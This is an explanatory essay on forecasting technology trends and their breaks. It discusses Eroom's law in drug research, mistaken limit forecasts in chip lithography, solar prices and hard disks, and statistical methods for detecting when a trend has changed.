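Unreliable laboratory results may be part of the reason spending per new medicine has risen. Studies have estimated that other laboratories could not reproduce 75–90% of preclinical findings published in prominent journals, according to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*.

The ratio alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed, because all four would make it fall. The causes also reinforce each other. For example, as generics fill the easier fields, companies move to diseases where their laboratory methods work badly.

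### Why a slightly better test can beat a hundred times more testing

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, tried to explain why results were so poor despite such large improvements in equipment. They modelled drug research as a series of decisions. A laboratory test or animal model gives each compound a score, the company keeps those that score above a cutoff, and later trials in people show which of them work.

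Predictive validity is how closely a test's ranking of compounds matches the ranking that patients' results would give. It is measured by a correlation coefficient, ρ (rho), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Testing more compounds helps because it allows a stricter cutoff. A company that tests 100,000 compounds for each one it keeps can require a score that only 1 in 100,000 reaches.

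A small example in the spirit of their model shows the effect. Suppose that one compound in a thousand would work in patients, which means that its true benefit is at least 3.09 standard deviations above average. A company tests 100,000 compounds and picks one that scores 4.26 standard deviations above average on the test, a level that 1 in 100,000 reaches. With ρ = 0.4:

1. The compound's expected benefit is 0.4 × 4.26, or 1.71 standard deviations above average.
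2. Its true benefit varies around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²), or 0.92.
3. To work, it must exceed expectations by (3.09 − 1.71) / 0.92, or about 1.5 of these smaller standard deviations.
4. The chance of that is 6.5%.

The same calculation for other cases gives the following chances that the chosen compound works.

| Compounds tested | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
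|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 6.5% | 13.4% | 25.3% |
| 1 million | 4.1% | 9.7% | 20.5% | 38.3% |
| 10 million | 5.4% | 13.5% | 28.6% | 51.5% |

Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 helps as much as testing 100 times as many compounds. If testing increased a hundredfold while ρ fell from 0.4 to 0.3, the overall result would be slightly worse than before. Scannell and Bosley suggest that most people in drug research would not notice a change of 0.1 because it would be lost in ordinary experimental noise.

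The result does not hold in every case. If the company tests only 1,000 compounds with ρ = 0.4, the chance is 2.2%. Testing ten times as many raises it to 4.0%, but improving ρ by 0.1 raises it only to 3.7%. Scannell and Bosley claimed the advantage for much, but not all, of the range they studied.

Several weaker tests in a row are also a poor substitute for one good test. In another of their calculations, where one candidate in ten is good, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 requires 14 candidates for each good one it finds, while three successive tests with correlations of 0.6 require 70.

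They then proposed that predictive validity may have fallen because good models become redundant once they have led to effective drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked in people, and once cheap generic versions existed, there was little money in finding more. Companies moved on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's and spreading cancers, where the models predict poorly. Because these models rarely lead to a cure, researchers keep using them for decades.

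The evidence that validity actually fell is thinner. The mathematics shows that a small fall could cancel a huge gain in speed, but nobody has measured the average validity of the models in use in 1960 and in 2010. Scannell and Bosley conceded that any estimates will be educated guesses at best, since nobody can test large numbers of drug candidates in people to check the models. Their hypothesis fits the history well, but so would some of the other explanations.

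Even a company that knows its models are poor may not invest in better ones. Cancer researchers told Scannell that competitors would learn which target a drug acts on as soon as early trial results came out, and could then develop their own drugs against it without having paid for the model. Scannell told Lubroth that training AI on data from poor models simply increases "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more hopeful about companies that first find tests that reflect human disease and then use AI to run them at scale.

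### The turn around 2010

Scannell and his colleagues named Eroom's law at about the time it stopped holding. In a 2020 analysis, Michael Ringel and colleagues dated the break to around 2010 and found a modest improvement afterwards. Scannell later said the ratio had "bumped around flat" since the break.

A flat ratio of spending to approvals is a large change from the old trend. Approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, so if the ratio is about the same, real spending must have roughly doubled too. Before 2010, doubling spending did not increase approvals. Had the old trend continued to 2026, the cost of a drug would have risen another 3.4-fold, from $2.17 billion to about $7.4 billion before inflation.

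Estimates of the actual cost are lower than that. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review based on the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials, puts it at over $3.5 billion per new drug. Inflation alone would have raised $2.17 billion to about $3 billion by 2023, so the real increase looks small, although the two estimates may not cover the same companies or costs. The review examines whether the recovery is structural or temporary, and found that companies still faced difficulties despite the recent stabilisation.

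Recent approvals have stayed high. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025 (FDA, *Advancing Health Through Innovation*, 2026), close to the average of about 47 a year since 2016 and above the average of 38 since 2007. It had approved 40 more by 11 September 2026 (FDA, *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026*, 2026), and Hume's *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far* (2026) counted 46 for the year by mid-October. At that pace, the year would end close to the 2018 record of 59.

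Scannell attributes the turn largely to genetics. When a disease has a simple genetic cause, researchers can identify the patients who share it and build laboratory models that predict well. This approach works best for rare diseases and some cancers, and much less well for common diseases, in which single genes play a smaller part. In 2025, half of the FDA's novel drugs were for rare diseases, which the agency defines as those affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the United States.

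The number of patients eligible for each new drug has fallen as a result. A ratio that counted patients who could benefit, instead of approvals, would show a smaller recovery. Scannell told Lubroth that financial returns in recent years were probably below what investors could expect elsewhere for similar risk, though they may have risen slightly of late because of the new weight-loss drugs.

Advance signals of the turn are hard to find. By 2010 returns had been falling for about ten years, which gave companies a reason to spend more carefully, and genetic methods were getting cheaper. But sequencing had been getting cheaper since the 1970s, throughout the decline, so in 2005 it was weak evidence of a coming change. The disappointment after 1997 was also a reason to distrust good news. Approvals also vary widely from year to year, rising from 22 in 2016 to 46 in 2017. In 2016 Scannell and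 Bosley described "what appears to be a real uptick" in approvals since about 2012, so even specialists recognised the change only after it had happened.

### Rising effort as a signal

Drug research is an extreme case of a common pattern, in which research productivity falls but advances keep coming at a steady rate. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in chip researchers, which means that research productivity in chips halved about every ten years. That is almost the same rate as Eroom's law, yet chip density kept doubling. Approvals of new drugs also held steady for decades.

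Both trends lasted because somebody could pay for the extra effort. A trend can therefore continue unbroken for forty years or more while the effort behind it rises. A forecaster who treated rising effort as a sign of an imminent break would have been wrong about chips every year from the 1970s onwards.

One objection to how Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity is that they define research output as a percentage growth rate, so a fixed number of researchers who add the same amount every year appear to become less productive. Doubling the 2,300 transistors on Intel's first processor, from 1971, meant adding 2,300, while doubling the 1.17 billion on a six-core processor from 2010 meant adding about 500,000 times as many. Measured by transistors added, each researcher achieved far more in 2010. The better measure depends on the question, but percentage growth is the right one for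 anyone who plans around a constant percentage rate, because they need to know how much research it takes to maintain that rate.

Research effort is also hard to measure. A chipmaker's research budget pays for goals other than density, such as saving power, and competing companies duplicate some of each other's work, so measured effort can rise without ideas becoming harder to find. Across the whole economy, a growing number of researchers may be spread over a growing number of products, with no decline in research productivity for any one product. Bloom and colleagues studied individual products such as chips largely to address this last objection.

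The size of the measured decline also depends on how spending is adjusted for prices. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the pay of skilled workers, which gives a rough count of researchers. Eroom's law uses spending adjusted only for general inflation. If scientists' pay had doubled in real terms between 1950 and 2010, higher pay would account for a factor of two in the hundredfold decline, leaving a factor of fifty. Objections like these can change the size of a decline considerably, but they would have to be very large to eliminate a decline as large as those in drugs or chips.

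Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in nearly every field they examined, including fields where output kept growing. Falling productivity is therefore little help in predicting which trend will break next. Comparing research spending with the income that pays for it is more useful. In the early 1960s the drug industry's net income was about twice its research spending, and today it spends more on research than it earns. The ratio of spending to income took about sixty years to double, so spending outgrew income by little more than 1% a year. A gap that small could persist for decades before it hurt investors, whose returns began to fall after about forty years.

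## Warnings that were wrong or early: chip lithography, solar panels and hard disks

Chip density kept growing through forty years of rising research effort, so rising effort was a poor warning of a breakdown. Calculated limits have misled forecasters just as badly. From 1977 onwards, experts kept predicting that light would soon be unable to print finer chip patterns. Solar panel prices stopped falling for several years in the mid-2000s, then fell faster than before. Hard disk makers passed one physical limit in the early 2000s, but their progress slowed sharply at the next.

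### How light prints a chip

Chipmakers print circuits by photolithography. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist, and a lens projects light onto it through a mask, which is a template of the pattern. A developer washes away the exposed resist, and what remains protects the silicon beneath it during the next manufacturing step. The width of the narrowest line that a machine can print follows a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

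resolution = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. The numerical aperture, NA, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The process factor k₁ covers everything else, including the chemistry of the resist and how tightly the factory controls each step. A smaller resolution means finer lines.

Wafers are never perfectly flat, so the image must also stay sharp over some distance above and below the surface. This distance is the depth of focus:

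depth of focus = k₂ × λ / NA²

where k₂ is about 0.5. Doubling the aperture halves the width of the narrowest line but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter.

### Limits that engineers kept passing

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, collected data on every commercial project to develop lithography machines from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed over a hundred people in the industry. Experts first predicted the limits of optical lithography with confidence in 1977. The smallest feature a machine can print is k₁ times the wavelength of its light, divided by the aperture of its lens. With the 436-nanometre light then in use, an aperture of about 0.167 and k₁ taken to be about 1, that was 2.6 micrometres. Few experts expected wavelengths much below 240 nanometres to be practical, which put the final limit at about 1.4 micrometres. They expected X-ray or electron-beam machines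 to take over before the end of the 1980s.

Larger lenses looked like a dead end because chipmakers wanted the depth of focus to be three times the resolution. With depth of focus equal to 0.5 × λ / NA² and resolution equal to λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength and NA the numerical aperture, this requires an aperture of 0.5 / 3, or 0.167, which lenses had already reached.

The table applies the formula to the values that engineers later achieved. The last two rows use typical figures for more recent machines.

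| Stage | Wavelength (nm) | Aperture | k₁ | Narrowest line (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977, light then in use | 436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 1977, shortest practical light | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Larger lenses, old light | 436 | 0.43 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Smaller depth of focus | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better resists and control | 240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Water between lens and wafer | 193 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
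| Extreme ultraviolet light | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.016 |

The 0.167 limit on aperture partly reflected the machines of the 1970s, which focused light with a type of mirror that is hard to build with larger apertures. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978, and by 1980 it was clear that chipmakers would adopt them widely. Nikon and Canon then entered the industry and made advances in lens design that Western companies took years to match.

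Chipmakers also learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution, which allowed numerical apertures of 0.5. Better resists and tighter control brought k₁ down to about 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories.

By the early 1990s, experts had moved the predicted limit of optical lithography to about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years. *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?* (Hogan, December 2002) reported that production machines routinely printed narrower lines. An article in Semiconductor Digest described another plan, then four years old, under which optical lithography would end after the 0.13-micrometre generation, and said the roadmap "didn't last long".

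### Why the calculations failed

The formula was correct, but forecasters treated the current values of the aperture and k₁ as permanent. Henderson argues that after years of small improvements to one design, people in the industry were so used to these values that they stopped seeing them as assumptions. In 1977 lithography engineers still had three quantities they could improve, whereas propeller designers had little left to adjust near the speed of sound.

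She also points out that if X-ray machines had taken over on schedule, historians would have explained the change as the inevitable result of the wavelength of light. Some such predictions may even cause what they predict, because companies that believe a method is finished move their research money to its rivals. Some research money did move in this case, with IBM alone spending over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

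Rival methods had to compete with optical machines that kept improving. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by the early 1990s a replacement for optical machines had to reach 0.1. X-ray masks also had to be the same size as the final pattern, while optical masks could be five times larger and were easier to make. According to SemiWiki, the X-ray effort rested mostly on the false belief that optical machines could not print features smaller than 0.25 micrometres. Electron beams had drawn lines thinner than 0.1 micrometres as early as 1960 but never replaced light in mass production. Pease concluded that a new technology has to be ten times better than the one it replaces.

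### Extreme ultraviolet light

Optical lithography eventually ran short of easy improvements. Chipmakers moved to 193-nanometre light and in the mid-2000s began putting water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the numerical aperture to 1.35. One exposure could then print lines about 40 nanometres wide. For finer patterns, they split each layer between two or more masks and exposed them separately, which worked but added steps and cost.

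Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about fourteen times shorter than the 193-nanometre light used in optical machines. The plan described in Semiconductor Digest included EUV as one of four candidates to replace optical machines at 0.10 micrometres. Chips of roughly that generation went into production around 2003, but TSMC and Samsung, two of the largest chipmakers, did not sell chips made with EUV in large numbers until 2019.

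Glass and air absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so EUV machines use mirrors in a vacuum. For years the light sources were also too weak to expose wafers at a profitable speed. EUV lithography arrived about sixteen years behind schedule, but chip density kept rising throughout the delay because chipmakers could extend the older method.

The rising price of lithography machines reflects the effort behind this progress. A machine cost a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s and two to three million dollars by the early 1990s. An EUV machine costs more than $150 million.

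### Density and cost per transistor

Whether predictions that Moore's law was about to end were right depended on which version of the law people meant. Constantin reported in *The Transistor Cliff* that, according to estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre generation. If so, Moore's law in its original form, which was about cost, broke in 2011 while the number of transistors per chip kept growing. These estimates are rough because chipmakers rarely publish wafer prices.

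Growth in transistor counts has slowed too. Nvidia's Rubin has about 62% more transistors than its 2024 predecessor, Blackwell, which has 208 billion. Both chips join two large pieces of silicon, so they are comparable. At the old pace, the count would have doubled in two years. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025 and says this generation is about 15% denser than the last.

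Constantin, writing around 2023, expected transistors to stop shrinking within a decade. One reason was a 2015 estimate that heat would make silicon transistors switch at random once their gates were 4 to 5 nanometres long, which chipmakers would probably reach by 2030. Another was a prediction by Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's planning body, that lithography would reach its limit around 2029. Constantin notes that the minimum gate length depends on the material, so these calculations share a weakness with the one from 1977. But there is less room to shrink this time, since some parts of a transistor are only a few atoms thick.

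Even if transistors stop shrinking, chipmakers can stack them. Constantin estimated that stacking and related methods could raise density at least tenfold by 2030, which would require growth of about 39% a year from 2023. The density gain from Blackwell to Rubin is 27% a year.

### The silicon shortage of 2004 to 2008

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013, according to Farmer and Lafond. The decline paused after Germany greatly increased its solar subsidies in 2004 and producers of purified silicon, the main material in most panels, could not keep up with demand. The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008) reported that silicon had risen from $25 a kilogram in 2003 to as much as $250 in 2008, and that panel prices had stopped falling.

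Panels then used roughly 10 grams of silicon per watt, so this increase would have raised the material cost of a watt from about 25 cents to $2.50 for a company paying the higher price. Many companies had long-term contracts and paid less. When a trade newspaper reported spot prices of $450 to $470 a kilogram, the analyst Travis Bradford said not to "believe the chatter" (*Global solar production surprisingly strong*, Greentech Media, 2008). He reasoned that at those prices panels would have to cost far more than the $3.75 a watt they were selling for. The arithmetic supports this, since the silicon alone would have cost about $4.50 a watt.

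Energy analysts usually compare solar prices with an experience curve, on which the price falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Historically, solar panel prices fell by about 20% per doubling. Cumulative capacity grew from 2 to about 10 gigawatts during the shortage, which is 2.3 doublings, so prices should have fallen by about 40%, but they rose. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, attributed roughly half of the increase to more expensive materials and the rest to subsidies, which had brought in customers willing to pay more.

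Nemet (2009), in *Interim monitoring of cost dynamics for publicly supported energy technologies*, asked whether such a departure was large enough to matter to governments deciding whether to keep paying for technologies that had suddenly become more expensive. By two measures of significance, wind power costs, which had also risen, were still within the range of earlier forecasts, but solar costs were outside it. *Interpreting Interim Deviations from Cost Projections for Publicly Supported Energy Technologies*, a June 2008 draft of the same work, reported this result while silicon was still scarce.

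A formal test had shown solar prices departing from their forecast, but this was a false alarm. Panel prices fell by 40% in 2011 alone, and from 2011 to 2013 they fell much faster than the experience curve predicted, according to Reichelstein and Sahoo (2016). Industry analysts attributed part of that drop to companies building too many factories, so it was partly temporary. But prices did not go back up to the old trend line. By 2024 panels cost roughly 10 cents a watt, having become about 17% cheaper each year since 2013, compared with 10% a year before then.

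The test correctly detected an unusual change in solar prices, but a price series cannot show whether the cause of a change will last. A government that had cancelled its programme on this evidence would have done so just before the steepest price fall on record. Nemet's calculations also give a reason for caution about continuing the subsidies. Their estimated cost varied more than tenfold depending on which years of price data went into the projection, so a government could not know how much it would have to spend.

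Better evidence about the cause was public at the time. Silicon is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. The shortage was of factories to purify it, and more were under construction. Greentech Media's *Polysilicon plant costs on the rise* described an American plant, started by the company REC in 2005, that would cost close to $800 million. It also reported that some analysts already expected an oversupply of silicon as early as 2008. *New Research Predicts End to Silicon Shortage* (Wang, 2008) covered a forecast that new production lines would end the shortage that year. Panel prices were still above the curve in 2009, so the forecast was somewhat early, but the new production lines did end the shortage.

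### Forecasts that solar growth would level off

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, repeatedly forecast that growth in solar installations would stall. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on such forecasts, cites a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions of the agency's annual World Energy Outlook with the real figures. Edition after edition projected that yearly installations would level off or even dip, and each time they kept rising. The world installed under 20 gigawatts in 2010 and about 600 in 2024.

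The agency's main scenarios work out what follows from the policies that governments have adopted or announced. It does not present them as predictions, though many readers used them as forecasts. One reason the scenarios were low is that governments kept adding new policies as panels became cheaper.

Cost projections were also too pessimistic. pv magazine reported that American solar costs fell further in less than ten years than projections had expected in 35. Battery packs fell from $450 to about $175 per kilowatt-hour by 2020, when the most optimistic projections were still around $250.

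Solar growth has slowed in many countries, sometimes for good and sometimes before another spurt. Worldwide, it has not yet begun to slow. A slowdown in one country is weak evidence about the rest. Growth must stop eventually, but the Outlook's scenarios were wrong about when. A later section covers the same difficulty in forecasts that AI progress would level off.

### The smallest stable magnet

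A hard disk stores data on spinning discs coated with tiny magnetic grains, and one bit covers perhaps 10 to 15 of them. The main measure of progress is areal density, the number of bits per square inch. StorageNewsletter calculated that it grew by an average of 41% a year from 1956 to 2014, the same rate as chip density, which doubled every two years. Growth slowed to about 25% a year for some twenty years in the middle of the period and then recovered to about 60%, so one slowdown had already proved temporary.

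To store more bits, engineers have to shrink the grains, because a bit with too few grains gives a noisy signal. But heat can flip a small grain at random. The average time before this happens is

τ = (1/f₀) × exp(K × V / (k_B × T))

where K is how strongly the material resists a change in its direction, V is the volume of the grain, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The factor f₀ is how often heat gives the grain a chance to flip, about a billion times a second.

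According to Semiconductor Digest, designers wanted KV to be at least 55 times k_B × T to keep data stable for more than five years. At that ratio, the formula gives an average of about 24 million years before a single grain flips. The margin allows for smaller-than-average grains and the magnetic pull of neighbouring bits. Halving the grain's volume cuts the ratio to 27.5 and the average time to about 15 minutes.

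A material with a higher K can keep smaller grains stable. But the drive's write head, the tiny electromagnet that records the data, must then produce a stronger field, and the strength of that field is limited. Engineers therefore need small, stable grains that the head can still write to.

### The 1997 limit and how disk makers passed it

Charap, Lu and He (1997), in *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities*, simulated magnetic grains and projected an upper bound on storage density of about 36 gigabits per square inch. They assumed the heads then available and longitudinal recording, the standard method at the time, in which the magnets lie flat along the track. Others put the limit as high as 100 gigabits per square inch.

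By 2006 Seagate, one of the largest disk makers, was selling drives that stored 108 to 133 gigabits per square inch. A chart in *Seventy Years of Disk Drives* by Seagate's research chief, Kryder (2006), has a line labeled "Charap's limit (broken)".

Disk makers had used two methods. One added a second, oppositely magnetised layer under the first. The pair was more stable against heat than a single thin layer, but the signal stayed as sharp. The other was perpendicular recording, which stands the magnets on end. The grains can then be taller, and the head produces a stronger field, so it can write on a material with a higher K.

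As with lithography, the calculation was sound for the method it described, but the method changed. Frey and Sun note that the projected limit had grown exponentially, during a period when density sometimes doubled in a year. By 2006 it was reasonable to think that disk engineers would always find a way past the limit.

### Forty per cent a year

Kryder expected perpendicular recording to reach its own limit at about 1,000 gigabits per square inch around 2012. The planned successor was heat-assisted magnetic recording, which uses iron-platinum grains. These stay stable at about a tenth of the area of the existing grains, but no head can write on them at normal temperatures. A laser therefore heats a spot to more than 400 °C so the head can write on it, and the data are stable once the spot cools.

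Kryder forecast a density of 14,000 gigabits per square inch for 2020. Growth of 40% a year from 133 gigabits in 2006 gives 14,800, so his forecast almost exactly continued the old trend. It relied on combining heat-assisted recording with bit-patterned media, in which each bit has its own magnetic island. His slides list as an obstacle that, at 1,000 gigabits, makers would need to print patterns of 12.5 nanometres, which the chip industry's roadmap did not provide for within ten years.

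Three years later, *After Hard Drives* (Kryder and Kim, 2009) compared disks with 13 possible rivals and again assumed growth of about 40% a year. *Hard Drive Directions* (Anderson, 2009), a Seagate presentation, used the same rate and warned that densities beyond 500 to 1,000 gigabits would require further innovations.

| Forecast made | Forecast | For | Largest drive on sale by then |
|---|---|---|---|
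| 2006, Kryder | 3 TB desktop drive | 2010 | 3 TB |
| 2006, Kryder | 12 TB desktop drive, heat-assisted | 2014 | About 8 TB |
| 2009, Kryder and Kim | 40 TB small two-disc drive at about $40 | 2020 | About 20 TB, full size and far dearer |
| 2014, industry roadmap | 100 TB drive | 2025 | About 36 TB |

The news report *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009) gave 14 terabytes for the small drive instead of 40, but that was still several times what a drive of that size held in 2020. The 2014 roadmap cut the forecast growth rate to 30%, according to AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014), but that was still far too high.

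Kryder and Kim's study also contained a false alarm. They expected flash memory, the type used in phones and memory cards, to reach technical limits before 2020 that would keep it from replacing disks. Flash makers avoided the limit on shrinking memory cells by stacking them in layers, and flash replaced disks in most laptops during the following decade. Large data centres still use disks because they cost less per terabyte.

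### The successor that came ten years late

Kryder's 2010 forecast was exactly right. Western Digital, Seagate's main rival, sold a 3-terabyte drive that year with four 750-gigabyte discs. The slowdown came later. CDRinfo's *Hard Drive Densities To Double by 2016* (2012) reported that perpendicular recording was nearing its limit and that Seagate had reached 1,000 gigabits per square inch in the laboratory with heat assistance. Commercial drives passed that density in April 2014 without heating, by overlapping the tracks like roof shingles.

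With overlapping tracks, a computer could no longer rewrite one piece of data without disturbing its neighbours, so operating systems or the drives themselves needed expensive changes. In July 2013 Seagate projected heat-assisted drives for 2014 and Western Digital for 2016. DSHR's Blog (2013) explained that the changes would be wasted effort if the new drives were a year away, but might be the only way to make even modest progress if they were four or five years away. Optimistic projections therefore gave customers less reason to prepare for a delay.

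Seagate did not ship heat-assisted drives in volume until early 2024. TechPowerUp reported at the launch that they held 3 terabytes per disc, the capacity Kryder had forecast for 2014. Capacity per disc had grown fourfold since 2010, or about 10% a year instead of the forecast 40%.

The successor, heat-assisted recording, has been working at scale since then. In March 2026 Seagate (2026) announced that two large cloud companies had approved drives of up to 44 terabytes. According to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*, Seagate was still the only company mass-producing heat-assisted drives, which had ten discs of at least 4 terabytes each. Shilov's (2026) *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* reports that the company plans to start testing 50-terabyte drives with customers in 2027 and has already sold most of its output through 2028. Capacity per disc rose from 3 to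 4 terabytes in about two years, or roughly 15% a year, which is faster than in the 2010s but still slower than the old rate.

### A supply shortage or a lasting limit

In October 2011, floods in Thailand closed factories that supplied much of the world's hard disks, and prices jumped. An observer in 2012 could easily have blamed the slowdown in hard disks on this shortage. But the shortage ended within a couple of years, and it could not explain why the density of data on disks had grown so little. Density was the better series to watch because it mostly reflects the technology, whereas price also reflects market conditions. A solar analyst in 2008 could have made a similar check by looking at how efficiently panels converted sunlight.

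When a technology runs into a shortage, it helps to ask whether money can produce more of the scarce thing in time. Purified silicon was scarce because there were too few factories, and its high price paid for building more. Hard disks needed small magnetic grains that stayed stable, which extra money could not supply as readily. Seagate demonstrated heat-assisted recording in the laboratory in 2012 and had strong commercial reasons to hurry, but it still took about twelve years to reach volume production. A later section applies this question to AI and the memory-chip shortage of 2026.

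| Case | What seemed to be running out | Could investment supply it within a few years? | Was a replacement in mass production? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography, 1977 | Resolution of light | Yes, through lenses and resists | No | Trend continued |
| Hard disks, 1997 | Stability of flat magnets | Yes, through layered coatings | No | Trend continued |
| Solar, 2004–2008 | Purified silicon | Yes, through new plants | Not needed | Trend resumed, then sped up |
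| Hard disks, 2012 | Stability of upright magnets | No | No | Growth fell from 40% to about 10% a year |

A replacement that is already selling in volume is good evidence that a trend will survive a limit. By 2006, disk makers were shipping perpendicular-recording drives just as the older longitudinal method reached its limit. The lack of a replacement is much weaker evidence that a trend will end. Neither X-ray nor electron-beam machines ever replaced light in mass production, yet chip density kept doubling for decades because optical lithography could be improved further than forecasters had calculated.

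The time a replacement needs also varies a lot. High-k insulators took about four years to get from Intel's announcement to production, while heat-assisted recording took twelve. High-k insulators had not yet reached the market in 2006, but a forecaster then could have compared the six years that Kryder gave perpendicular recording with older cases and doubted the 2014 date.

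## What the data series alone can show

Judging how long a replacement such as heat-assisted recording will take requires some knowledge of the engineering. Someone who has only the yearly figures must instead look for new data that fall outside the forecast range. How soon that happens depends on the size of the break, the length of the record and how much the series varies from year to year.

### The range around a forecast

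Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk, in which the noise, K, is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. A forecaster estimates the average yearly change, μ, from the last m changes and extends it τ years ahead. The standard error, which is the typical size of the forecast's miss, is then

standard error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term covers future shocks, which accumulate. The second covers error in the estimate of μ, which repeats every year. If K is 0.10 (shocks of roughly 10%) and m is 20, the standard error ten years ahead is 0.39. A range of two standard errors either side then runs from the forecast divided by 2.2 to the forecast multiplied by 2.2. With only five past changes (m = 5), the factor is 3.

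The estimate of the trend, μ, is the total change divided by the number of years, so it depends only on the first and last figures. More frequent data, such as monthly figures, would improve the estimate of the noise but leave the trend as uncertain as before.

Farmer and Lafond's test against history used 6,391 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Correlated shocks can explain the gap, since they cancel out less often than independent ones. With a parameter θ for the share of each shock that carries over into the next year, the squared standard error becomes

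K² / (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well, but estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. The right value is therefore uncertain, and the higher figure may be compensating for other faults in the model.

Their forecast errors also shrank as they used more past data, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. If rates of progress changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse. But progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few of the records are long enough to test this.

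### How long a break takes to show

Suppose that a break removes a share c of the yearly trend, so that c is 0.5 if the rate halves and 1 if progress stops. The data then move away from the forecast by c × |μ| each year. Setting this gap equal to two standard errors and solving for the time gives

τ = q / (1 − q/m), where q = (2r/c)²

and r is the noise divided by the yearly trend, K/|μ|. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that noise was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly trend. That makes r a little over three quarters for fast-improving technologies and close to 1 for one that gets 10% cheaper a year.

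With r = 0.75 and 20 years of data, if the rate halves, q is 9 and the wait is 9 / (1 − 0.45), or 16.4 years. If progress stops completely, q is 2.25 and the wait is about two and a half years. The table shows how the wait in years changes with the other quantities.

| Noise ÷ trend | Years of past data | Rate halves | Progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 90 | 2.9 |
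| 0.75 | 20 | 16.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 11.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.75, with θ = 0.63 | 20 | About 100 | 4.7 |

With nine or fewer years of data and the same noise, a halving of the rate never produces a gap of more than two standard errors, because the uncertainty about the old rate grows as fast as the gap. When noise is a fifth of the trend, a halving shows in about eight months, but none of the 53 technologies was that smooth. The lowest ratio of noise to trend, for geothermal electricity, was a little under a half.

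These waits are also somewhat optimistic. They end when the expected gap reaches the threshold, and in about half of cases the real gap would take longer. An observer who checks every year risks a false alarm at each check, with a probability that starts at about one in twenty.

Applying the simple formula to four of Farmer and Lafond's cost records gives very different results:

| Cost of | Yearly trend (log) | Noise | Yearly changes | Wait if rate halves | Wait if progress stops |
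|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 4 years | 1 year |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 19 | 6.5 years | 1.3 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 36 | 17 years | 3 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 33 | Never | 12 years |

Solar module prices show how wide these ranges can be. Farmer and Lafond's method, started from the 2013 price of 82 cents a watt with θ = 0.63, gives a middle forecast of 27 cents for 2024 and a two-standard-error range from 6 cents to $1.28. The actual price was roughly 10 cents, or about 8 cents in 2013 dollars, so it stayed inside the range even though prices had fallen much faster than the old trend. The range was this wide partly because price swings around the silicon shortage had raised the noise estimate.

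Clock speed broke from its trend much more sharply. Its yearly trend fell by about three quarters after November 2002. If clock speed was as noisy as a typical technology and had a 20-year record, its gap from the old trend line would have passed two standard errors after about five years, in late 2007, more than three years after Intel cancelled its faster chips. Clock speed was already below the old line by 2003, but this is much weaker evidence, because a technology whose trend is continuing also falls below its line about half the time.

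### Forecasting from production instead of time

Experience curves use cumulative production instead of the date, but this may do little to reveal a break sooner. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared them with a plain time trend on 51 products and technologies. The experience curves forecast only slightly better, even though they were given the true future production, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction.

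Cumulative production grows very smoothly, because a bad year for sales hardly changes the total made since a product began. If production grows by about 10% a year and fluctuates by 10%, their formula gives fluctuations of only about 2% in the growth of cumulative production. Cumulative production is therefore almost a straight line over time on a logarithmic scale, so it carries almost the same information as the date.

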